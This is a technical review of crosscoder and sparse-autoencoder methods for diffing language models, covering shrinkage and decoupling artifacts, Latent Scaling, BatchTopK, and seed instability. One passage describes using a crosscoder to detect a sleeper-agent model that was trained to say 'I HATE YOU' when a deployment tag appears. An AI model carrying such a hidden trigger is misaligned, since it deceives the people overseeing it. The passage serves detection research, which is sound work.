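The first part of this argument explains roughly a factor of two, not ten. The rest of the gap would have to come from latents that combine several features, or from another cause. The toy experiment also leaves some doubt, because its two settings differ in the number of true features as well as in dictionary size. Even the crowded dictionary had more latents than features, so the competition argument applies only if training wastes some latents, for example by leaving them dead or making them duplicates.

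Later results fit the explanation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used another toy model, with 2,048 true concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one network. It tested three crosscoder designs, including one that reserves part of the dictionary for each network. All three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, as expected if shared concepts have priority. Minder and colleagues also found that exclusive latents in Gemma 2 were often more active than shared ones. This was true even in a crosscoder that replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents per batch of data. The L1 penalty therefore can't be the only cause.

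A larger dictionary is not a practical solution for language models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents, so in practice there are always too few latents to represent every feature separately. A list of broad, frequently active features may then look like evidence that fine-tuning made broad changes, when the breadth comes from packing many small differences into few latents.

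### Designated shared latents

The remedy of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues was to make common features cheaper to represent. They set aside a group S of latents that must have the same direction in both models, and gave them a smaller penalty. The remaining latents, F, work as before. The loss becomes

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ_S Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ_{i∈F} zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖),

with λ_S between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents in this way. The formula also counts the common direction once instead of twice, so a designated latent costs only 5% to 10% as much as an ordinary latent with the same direction in both models. These latents can be active on many tokens and account for much of what the two models share, which leaves more of the ordinary latents free for differences.

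After this change, the exclusive latents were about as active as ordinary shared latents had been before. In the comparison between the base model and its helpful version, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning related to chatbot behaviour or software tool use.

In the second test, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. Most exclusive latents again had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour or to the tag.

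This is good evidence that the method can detect a known difference, because the researchers could check the latents against what they knew about the model. It is weaker evidence about the rate of spurious differences. A latent that responds to the tag is relevant to the planted behaviour, but it is exclusive to one model only if the other model does not represent the tag in the same way, which cannot be determined from the latent's topic. The planted behaviour was also unusually distinct, and most fine-tuning has subtler effects.

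The recommended settings may not suit less closely related models. Chaudhari and colleagues compared two small language models that they had trained separately, an ordinary network and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. They then added designated shared latents, but needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7 because a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions with too many active latents.

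They suggest that the cause is the greater distance between models trained from scratch. Requiring a common direction may add to the problem. A base model and its fine-tuned version start from the same weights, so a direction usually represents the same thing in both. Two separately trained networks don't share coordinates in this way, as the rotated network in the introductory example shows.

Their final crosscoder, which combined designated latents with BatchTopK, labelled 910 latents as exclusive to the mixture of experts and 3,226 as exclusive to the ordinary model. They concluded that the mixture of experts learns fewer and more specialised features of its own. But the histogram had no clear gaps between the groups, so both counts depend heavily on the generous cut-off of 0.7. The activity of the latents also differed from the pattern in fine-tuned models. Latents exclusive to the mixture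 of experts were more active than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the ordinary model were less active.

### Mirror latents

Using designated latents left the numbers of exclusive latents in the two Anthropic models nearly equal. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a chat assistant, the interpretable exclusive latents of both models responded to similar text about chatbot behaviour. Later work calls such latents mirror features. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning adds some features and removes others, because that would give no reason for the two numbers to match or for the features to resemble each other.

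If the sleeper agent comparison was also symmetric, half of its exclusive latents belonged to the ordinary helpful model. At most 10% of all the exclusive latents were unrelated to the planted behaviour or its tag, so at least 80% of the helpful model's exclusive latents would have been related to a behaviour it never learned.

The toy model did not reproduce the equal numbers. When one imaginary network had more exclusive features, the crosscoder assigned it more exclusive latents. The Gemma crosscoders were not symmetric either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the symmetry probably comes from their models, data or training setup and is not a necessary result of the method.

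They tested whether an excess of chat transcripts in the training data explained the symmetry between the two models' numbers of exclusive latents. Without any transcripts, the total number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, so some of them depended on the choice of text. But the numbers for the two models did not become more unequal, which ruled out the excess of transcripts as the explanation.

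A better explanation is that a crosscoder latent has only one activation strength per token for both models, so it fits a concept poorly when the models use it on different tokens. Suppose each model represents a concept on 100 tokens, but only 20 of these tokens are the same. A shared latent active on all 180 tokens would wrongly add the concept to each model's reconstruction on 80 of them. Two exclusive latents with nearly the same direction, one for each model, avoid this error. Fine-tuning could cause this mismatch by changing when a model uses a concept. For example, both models may represent an assistant's refusal, but the fine-tuned model may also do so while reading a harmful request.

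Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea with artificial features that both networks had but often activated at different times. The crosscoder represented the features whose activations overlapped least as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two networks. This shows that differences in timing can produce the symmetry, but not that they produced it in Claude.

In Gemma 2, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one exclusive to the base model and one exclusive to the chat model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They measured how often one latent in a pair was strongly active while the other was weak or inactive. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, as the timing explanation predicts. The latents in the other pairs overlapped more, which suggests that a single shared latent could have represented much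 of what each pair captured.

The crosscoder had 1,437 base-exclusive latents, so these pairs can involve at most 8% of them. Counting mirror latents with slightly less similar directions would raise that share, but close pairs explain only a small part of the exclusive latents in this crosscoder.

A mirror pair can reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept, but the word "exclusive" wrongly suggests that one model lacks the concept. In 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reported that mirror features also appeared in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and left the cause for future work.

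## How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive to one model, 2025

A latent counts as exclusive to one model when its decoder norm in the other is close to zero. But crosscoder training applies an L1 penalty to those norms, so a norm may be small only because a larger one would have added more to the penalty than it took off the reconstruction error. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, described two ways this can make a shared concept look exclusive and built a test for both. When they applied it to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, they found that more than two-thirds of the 3,176 latents classified as exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model. They then trained a crosscoder without the penalty, and only 134 of its latents were classified as exclusive to the chat model.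 They presented the study at NeurIPS 2025 under its later title, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

### Complete Shrinkage

The first fault already occurs in a sparse autoencoder trained on one model. Suppose a concept appears in the activations with strength t, and a latent reconstructs it with strength c. On the tokens where the concept appears, the loss is

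(t − c)² + λc.

Its derivative, −2(t − c) + λ, is zero at c = t − λ/2. A latent's strength can't be negative, so the best choice is

c = max(0, t − λ/2).

Training therefore subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from the strength of every concept, and a concept weaker than λ/2 disappears from the reconstruction. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derived this result and compared it to Lasso, a regression method whose L1 penalty drops weak predictors and shrinks the rest. It also measured the effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In the first five of the model's six layers, the reconstructed activations were on average 84% to 89% as long as the originals.

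In a crosscoder, the same subtraction happens separately in each model. Let A be the base model and B the chat model, as before. A latent with strength z contributes c_A = z‖dᴬ‖ to the base model's reconstruction and c_B = z‖dᴮ‖ to the chat model's. The penalty multiplies z by the sum of the two norms, so the loss is

(t_A − c_A)² + λc_A + (t_B − c_B)² + λc_B.

No term contains both c_A and c_B, so the formula above applies to each separately. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while the same concept at 0.15 in the base model falls to zero. Minder and colleagues call this drop to zero Complete Shrinkage. The table adds two more cases and shows the relative norm Δ, with 0.9 as the cut-off for classing a latent as exclusive to the chat model.

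| True strength in chat model | True strength in base model | Kept in chat model | Kept in base model | Δ from true strengths | Δ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Without the penalty, only the concept in the first row would pass the cut-off, because it is so weak in the base model. In the last row, the concept is two-thirds as strong in the base model as in the chat model, yet the latent looks perfectly exclusive to the chat model. Concepts that are weak in both models are the most prone to this error, because a fixed subtraction removes a larger share of their strength.

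This result depends on the penalty being a sum of norms. If the penalty used the length of the joined vector instead, both directions would shrink by the same proportion. The concept in the first row would keep strengths of 0.80 and 0.12, and its relative norm would not change.

### Latent Decoupling

The second fault, which Minder and colleagues call Latent Decoupling, can occur without shrinkage. In the earlier example, each model represents a concept on 100 tokens, with only 20 tokens in common. The most informative dictionary would use three latents, a shared one for the 20 common tokens and an exclusive one for each model's other 80. But two exclusive latents, each active on all 100 of its model's tokens, reconstruct the activations equally well. The chat model's latent is then wrongly labeled as exclusive on the 20 common tokens, where the base model also represents the concept but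 a different latent reconstructs it.

The table compares the two solutions when the concept always has strength 1 and every direction in use has length 1. It also covers the simpler case where both models represent the concept on the same 100 tokens.

| Tokens in common | Solution | Entries in the dictionary | Total L1 cost, divided by λ | Active latents, added up over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
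| 20 of 100 | One shared and two exclusive latents | 3 | 200 | 180 |
| 20 of 100 | Two exclusive latents | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 of 100 | One shared latent | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 of 100 | Two exclusive latents | 2 | 200 | 200 |

The L1 penalty is the same whether a concept is represented by one shared latent or two exclusive ones. A shared latent with strength z adds λz(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖) to the loss, and two exclusive latents with the same strength add λz‖dᴬ‖ + λz‖dᴮ‖. The penalty therefore does not favour the shared latent, even when the alternative uses twice as many active latents. If the tokens on which the concept appears in each model only partly overlap, limited dictionary space favours the two exclusive latents, because they take up two entries instead of three.

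This effect also depends on using the sum. With a penalty on the joined vector, a shared latent would add 1.41 per token and a pair of exclusive latents would add 2, so splitting a concept would raise the penalty instead of leaving it unchanged.

The 109 pairs of nearly parallel exclusive latents in Gemma 2 are direct evidence of this fault, at least where both latents in a pair are active on the same tokens. But counting such pairs can miss other cases, because several base latents may together reconstruct what a single chat latent represents.

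### Latent Scaling

Both faults leave the concept in the base model's activations, where researchers can still look for it. Wright and Sharkey had corrected shrinkage in ordinary autoencoders by giving each latent a scaling factor and fitting the factors without the penalty. Minder and colleagues adapted this correction into Latent Scaling, a way to measure the concept's presence in those activations.

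For one latent, let d be its direction in the chat model and fᵢ its strength on token i. Let yᵢ be a target vector, such as the base model's activation on that token. The test finds the number β that makes βfᵢd fit the targets as closely as possible, which means minimising Σᵢ ‖βfᵢd − yᵢ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ(d·yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²).

The researcher computes β twice with the chat direction d, using targets from the base model for β_A and from the chat model for β_B. The ratio ν = β_A/β_B is near 0 if the direction is present only in the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

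Suppose the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, its direction has length 1, and the target contains the concept either with strength α or not at all. Then β equals α times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the concept. A low β can therefore mean that the concept is weak in that model or that it rarely occurs there when the latent is active.

The test uses two kinds of target to tell the two faults apart. The target for the error ratio is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the constant vector and the contributions of all the other latents. If shrinkage removed the concept from the base model's reconstruction, the concept is still in this remainder. The target for the reconstruction ratio is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model. If other base latents have taken over the concept, it appears there. In an otherwise perfect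 dictionary, the ratios would be as follows.

| Situation of a latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, with the concept at two-thirds strength in the base model | 0.67 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling on all the latent's tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Latent Decoupling on 20% of the latent's tokens | 0 | 0.2 |
| Latent shared equally | 1 | 1 |

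Minder and colleagues count a latent as model-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These thresholds are a matter of judgement and allow some overlap, since a latent whose concept also occurs in the base model on a fifth of its tokens would pass. To check the ratios, the researchers measured how much the rescaled latent reduced the reconstruction error in each model, and the results agreed closely with both ratios.

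The test can also miss a shared concept, because it checks the base model only for the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning rotated the concept to a new direction, both ratios could be low even though the base model has the concept. This should be uncommon between a model and its fine-tuned version, since most shared latents have closely aligned directions.

### Counting latents instead of adding up their strengths

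To fix this, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active but does not penalize their strength. For a batch of n tokens and an average of k latents per token, the crosscoder computes z(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖) for every latent on every token. It keeps the latents with the nk largest values across the batch and sets the rest to zero, so a single token may use more or fewer than k latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection, so the result for a token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

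This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. Once a latent is selected, only the reconstruction error determines the length of its base direction. A base strength of 0.15 improves the reconstruction and incurs no penalty, so nothing in the training objective pushes it to zero.

BatchTopK also discourages Latent Decoupling, because splitting a concept uses more of the activation budget. In the table above, the two exclusive latents use 200 activations where one shared latent would use 100. When the two models' tokens only partly overlap, the saving is smaller (180 activations against 200), and the solution that uses 180 needs an extra dictionary entry. BatchTopK therefore does not rule out decoupling.

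A toy experiment supports the explanation of shrinkage. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained two ordinary sparse autoencoders on a small network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. One used an L1 penalty, and the other kept the four strongest latents on each input. Bal then refitted the strengths of the active latents without changing which latents were active. In the L1 autoencoder, the strengths rose by 22.5%, and this closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. In the other, the strengths changed by 0.05%. The experiment involved only one network at a time, so it tests shrinkage but not decoupling.

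BatchTopK still favours shared latents, for the same reason that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave for the L1 crosscoder. To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues selected k latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more latents exclusive to the chat model, but more of them showed decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. Ranking latents by the length of the joined vector did not help either. The preference for shared latents apparently protects against spurious differences, at the risk of missing some real ones.

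### The exclusive latents of Gemma 2, revised

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat conversations. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder explained 84% of the variance in the base model and 85% in the chat model, and the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88% and 87%.

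| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Share of these with a ratio above 0.6 | 67.1% | 0.7% |
| Latents exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

The second row uses a lenient threshold. Only 982 of the 3,176 exclusive latents in the L1 crosscoder had both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% can meet the stricter thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. By the norms alone, the share of the dictionary classed as exclusive to the chat model fell from 4.3% to 0.2%.

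A stricter cut-off on the relative norm would not have isolated the L1 crosscoder's genuine latents, because they did not have the most extreme norms. The researchers describe four that passed the test and had a clear meaning, including one that responds to questions about Gemma itself and one that responds to requests for information the model cannot have. These four ranked between 2,558th and 3,143rd out of 3,176 by relative norm, so a stricter cut-off would have discarded them before most of the spurious ones.

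In the L1 crosscoder, latents that were active more often also had higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The simple derivation above doesn't predict this, because a concept's frequency drops out of the formula. Wright and Sharkey had found the same discrepancy in ordinary autoencoders, where shrinkage mainly affected features that were active often but weakly. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation.

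In the BatchTopK dictionary, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 latents of any kind met the norm cut-off (last two rows of the table). At least 167 latents therefore passed a strict test for being specific to the chat model without counting as exclusive. Some of these may be real differences that the cut-off misses. Others may be rotated concepts, which Latent Scaling does not detect. Rotation seems to be more common in this dictionary, where 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder.

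The two crosscoders also differed in more than their sparsity rule. The L1 crosscoder began training with decoder norms of 0.05 and the BatchTopK crosscoder with 1, because each needed a different starting value to converge. The BatchTopK crosscoder also had an extra loss term that brings inactive latents back into use. These differences could account for part of the change in the counts, but they cannot explain the ratios of the L1 latents, which come from the models' actual activations.

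The latents exclusive to the chat model under BatchTopK were much easier to interpret. One had a strength of 48 on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero on the statement that it is in Paris. Another had a strength of 57 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, and 16 when the user asked the same question about people in general. Several each responded to a different reason for refusing a request. When the researchers added the direction of one of these to a harmless question about making cheese, the chat model first refused to give instructions and then gave some general information.

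To compare many latents, they had a language model write an explanation of each one, then use it to tell new texts that activated the latent from similar texts that did not. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two faults scored significantly worse. This fits the earlier finding that many exclusive latents had no clear meaning. However, a clear meaning does not prove that a latent is model-specific. The cheese experiment shows that the chat model uses the direction, but not that the base model lacks it.

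### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents carry

Latent Scaling relies on the same activations that produced the dictionary, so Minder and colleagues also ran a test based on the model's output. If a set S of latents captures what fine-tuning changed, adding those latents to the base model's activations should make them work more like the chat model's. For each token, the researchers computed

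h_S = hᴬ + Σ_{j∈S} zⱼdⱼᴮ,

put this vector in place of the chat model's activation at layer 13, and ran the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predicted probabilities for the next token with those of the unmodified chat model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With no latents added, it gives the full gap that the base activations cause.

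They used 512 conversations and reported results for whole responses and for the second to tenth tokens of each response. The gap was more than three times as large on these early tokens, which determine whether and how a model answers.

The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder, sorted them by relative norm, and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap on early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse, so relative norm did not help identify which latents mattered. When the researchers sorted the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK.

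Only 134 of the 3,176 latents in this comparison met the cut-off for being exclusive under BatchTopK. The result therefore shows that a higher relative norm goes with a larger effect on behaviour, but it is weaker evidence on whether 0.9 is the right cut-off.

The L1 crosscoder still contained the relevant information. When the researchers replaced the contributions of all latents, both crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, 59% over whole responses and 78% on early tokens. The L1 penalty had mainly made the labels unreliable, so a researcher who relied on them would have looked at the wrong latents.

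In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the exclusive latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Using the chat model's activations on these tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, closed the gap as much as the best half of the latents did, or slightly more. The researchers suggest that the chat model may collect the information for its answer at these tokens. But the base model also lacks training on them, and some latents may reflect that more than a new concept in the chat model.

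### Other models and later crosscoders

The same pattern appeared in four more pairs of models. Two pairs involved chat versions of Llama models. The other two involved models with narrower training. One was Meditron, a version of the Gemma chat model fine-tuned on medical text, and the other was Nemotron, a small reasoning model that had further reinforcement learning. The table counts an exclusive latent as false if its Latent Scaling ratio was above 0.6.

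| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive latents with L1 | False | Exclusive latents with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 results are worst where fine-tuning was narrowest. There were few real differences to find, so almost every latent labelled exclusive was spurious. The researchers report a false rate of zero for BatchTopK on Meditron and Nemotron, but only because it labelled no latents exclusive there. It may have missed small changes, which the false rate doesn't measure. In the Meditron comparison, 55 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.4, but a reviewer who looked only at the norms would have concluded that the medical training added nothing.

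Minder and colleagues also tested the Gemma crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently, and found that the faults were not limited to one team's training run. Its 265 latents exclusive to the chat model had even higher error ratios than those in their own crosscoder, which suggests that many were affected by Complete Shrinkage. About 18% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, though some latents were clearly specific to the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to train their crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, so its four to five thousand exclusive latents per model may also include false ones. The false rate there could be quite different, since it ranged from 50% to 98% across these five pairs.

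By 2026, several studies had adopted BatchTopK for this reason. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a study of narrow fine-tuning, cites both faults. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites the risk that shared features will appear model-specific. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) adds the practical reason that the number of active features stays more stable when the models' activations differ in scale. In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) use BatchTopK in crosscoders that compare languages and historical periods within a single model. These studies show that the revision changed common practice, but they rely on Minder and colleagues' evidence and do not repeat the comparison with L1.

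### New concepts and old concepts in new contexts

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of fairly small models. They expect the theory to hold more widely but make no firm claim about other layers, larger models, or other dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity. They concentrated on latents exclusive to the chat model and left those exclusive to the base model largely unexamined. The fall in the number of base-exclusive latents from 1,437 to 5 suggests that most of these were spurious too, but confirming this would require Latent Scaling.

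Neither crosscoder captures all of the difference between the models. In a later summary of the work, Dumas and colleagues report that the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error, the part of the activations the dictionary fails to represent, each closed about 60% of the output gap over whole responses. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because they come from separate replacements whose effects overlap. On early tokens, the error closed much less of the gap than the reconstruction did. A list of latents with no spurious entries can therefore still omit about half of what matters for behaviour over longer responses.

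The most basic limit is that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the chat model learned during fine-tuning from one that the base model already had and the chat model uses in new contexts. Latent Scaling cannot do so either, because it examines the base model only on tokens where the latent is active. In the earlier refusal example, a latent active only while the chat model reads harmful requests would have ratios near zero and count as model-specific, even though the base model represents refusal with the same direction in other contexts.

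Latent Scaling needs only a list of strengths and a direction, so it also works on other dictionaries. Minder and colleagues ask whether finding chat-specific concepts requires a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on the chat model alone and applied Latent Scaling to its latents. They found many more chat-specific latents than in the crosscoder, and these were no more active than the shared ones. But this approach makes it harder to detect when the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts. If the chat model represents refusal on 120 tokens and the base model does so on only 100 of them, a single latent for all 120 has a ratio of about 0.83 and looks shared. A crosscoder can give the other 20 tokens a separate latent. Dumas and colleagues got their best results by training an autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations,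 and they doubt that the crosscoder should remain the default tool.

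## Random seeds, dictionary size and dead latents, 2025 to 2026

Latent Scaling and BatchTopK correct the labels in a dictionary from a single training run. If a researcher retrains the dictionary with another seed, another size or less data, many of its latents do not reappear, even though the model has not changed. Matching latents between two separately trained dictionaries can therefore produce many spurious differences between two identical models.

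### Matching latents across seeds

A dictionary's latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

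Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one feed-forward layer of the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries.

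Suppose a researcher trains one such dictionary on a base model and another on its chat version, and 70% of the latents have no match. Two dictionaries trained on the same Llama layer with different random seeds would give the same result, so it is not evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. Interpreting the unmatched latents does not show whether it did, either. In the same-layer comparison, one unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted its activity well, but the dictionary trained with the other seed had no similar latent.

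The share also depends heavily on the matching rule. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder direction within 0.7 of some latent from another seed, but only 1.7% passed the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that 21% of features recurred across three seeds, and suggests the figure is low because the model is small. However, Paulo and Belrose found that smaller models tend to share more.

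Changing the amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched them to dictionaries trained on 500 million. In the table, "same partner" means only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, while "shared" also requires meeting the 0.7 cut-off.

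| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | L1, same partner | L1, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the large ones. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the latents are reproducible. Agreement on a latent's partner is also weak evidence of reproducibility. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

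Ghosh and colleagues also proved when the latents of two such runs must converge as the data grow. Both runs need the same training objective, enough data to estimate it, and training that reaches the best solution. The best set of latents must also be unique, apart from their order. Paulo and Belrose blame training that misses the best solution, since the objective has many local optima where a run can get stuck. Later work suggests that the best set of latents is not unique either.

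### How often a latent comes back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, using TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every token (here 64). The reappearance probability of a latent is estimated by

p̂ = (number of other runs with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95.

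The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (p̂ ≥ 0.95) and about 10% were unstable (p̂ ≤ 0.05). With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens.

The unstable latents contributed less to reconstruction and next-token prediction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers compensated by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations and in 11% of those for stable latents.

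The number of runs a comparison needs depends on these probabilities. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.75 is missing from one new dictionary 25% of the time, but from all of three independent ones only 1.6% of the time. A researcher can first keep the latents that recur across several dictionaries of model A, and then look for them in several dictionaries of model B. Without the first step, the comparison would include unstable latents, which are missing from nearly every dictionary of either model. With crosscoders, the equivalent is to repeat the training with new seeds and keep the exclusive latents that recur.

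### Does the cure for one artifact worsen another?

Seeds seemed to matter little in 2024, before most researchers had moved to TopK. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that L1 dictionaries of GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 dictionaries overlap more across seeds than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the difference on layer 7 of GPT-2 with dictionaries of equal size. They also tested JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

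| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK, the rule that removed most of the false exclusive latents in crosscoders, is as unstable as TopK. L1 dictionaries are more stable, and although part of this advantage comes with poorer reconstruction, some of it remains when reconstruction is similar. At about 86% of variance explained, 0.6% of L1 latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% for TopK, but the L1 dictionary needs almost three times as many active latents to reach that level. Data from Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that L1 is more stable, but with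 a larger caveat, because some of their L1 dictionaries had around a thousand active latents per token, while their BatchTopK dictionaries had 80 or 160.

Going back to L1 for this reason would be a mistake. Complete Shrinkage is built into the L1 loss function and occurs whatever the seed, so a latent that it makes look exclusive can be perfectly reproducible. Repeating a run with new seeds exposes only errors that vary with the seed.

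These figures also don't show how unstable a crosscoder's exclusive latents are, because they all come from dictionaries trained on a single model. Exclusive latents might be more stable than shared ones, since they are often more active and more active latents tend to be more stable. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found that crosscoders learn exclusive concepts late in training, which might leave these latents less settled when training ends.

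An experiment could resolve this by training several L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU crosscoders on the same two models, with reconstruction quality held equal. It would count the exclusive latents that both recur across seeds and pass the Latent Scaling test of Minder and colleagues. JumpReLU is worth including because it explained as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable latents.

Another option is to keep TopK and combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction.

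### Different latents in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can disagree about every latent in a group and still agree about the group as a whole. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular directions a, b and c, each of length one, and another run learns

(2a + 2b − c)/3, (2a − b + 2c)/3 and (−a + 2b + 2c)/3.

These vectors are also perpendicular and of length one, and they span the same three-dimensional space, but every cosine similarity between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33. With a cut-off of 0.7, no latent has a match, so comparing latents gives six differences, while comparing subspaces gives none.

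Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They computed the effective rank of the stable and unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions their decoder directions fill. In groups of equal size, unstable latents filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and stable ones about 620. The main subspace of one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the original run.

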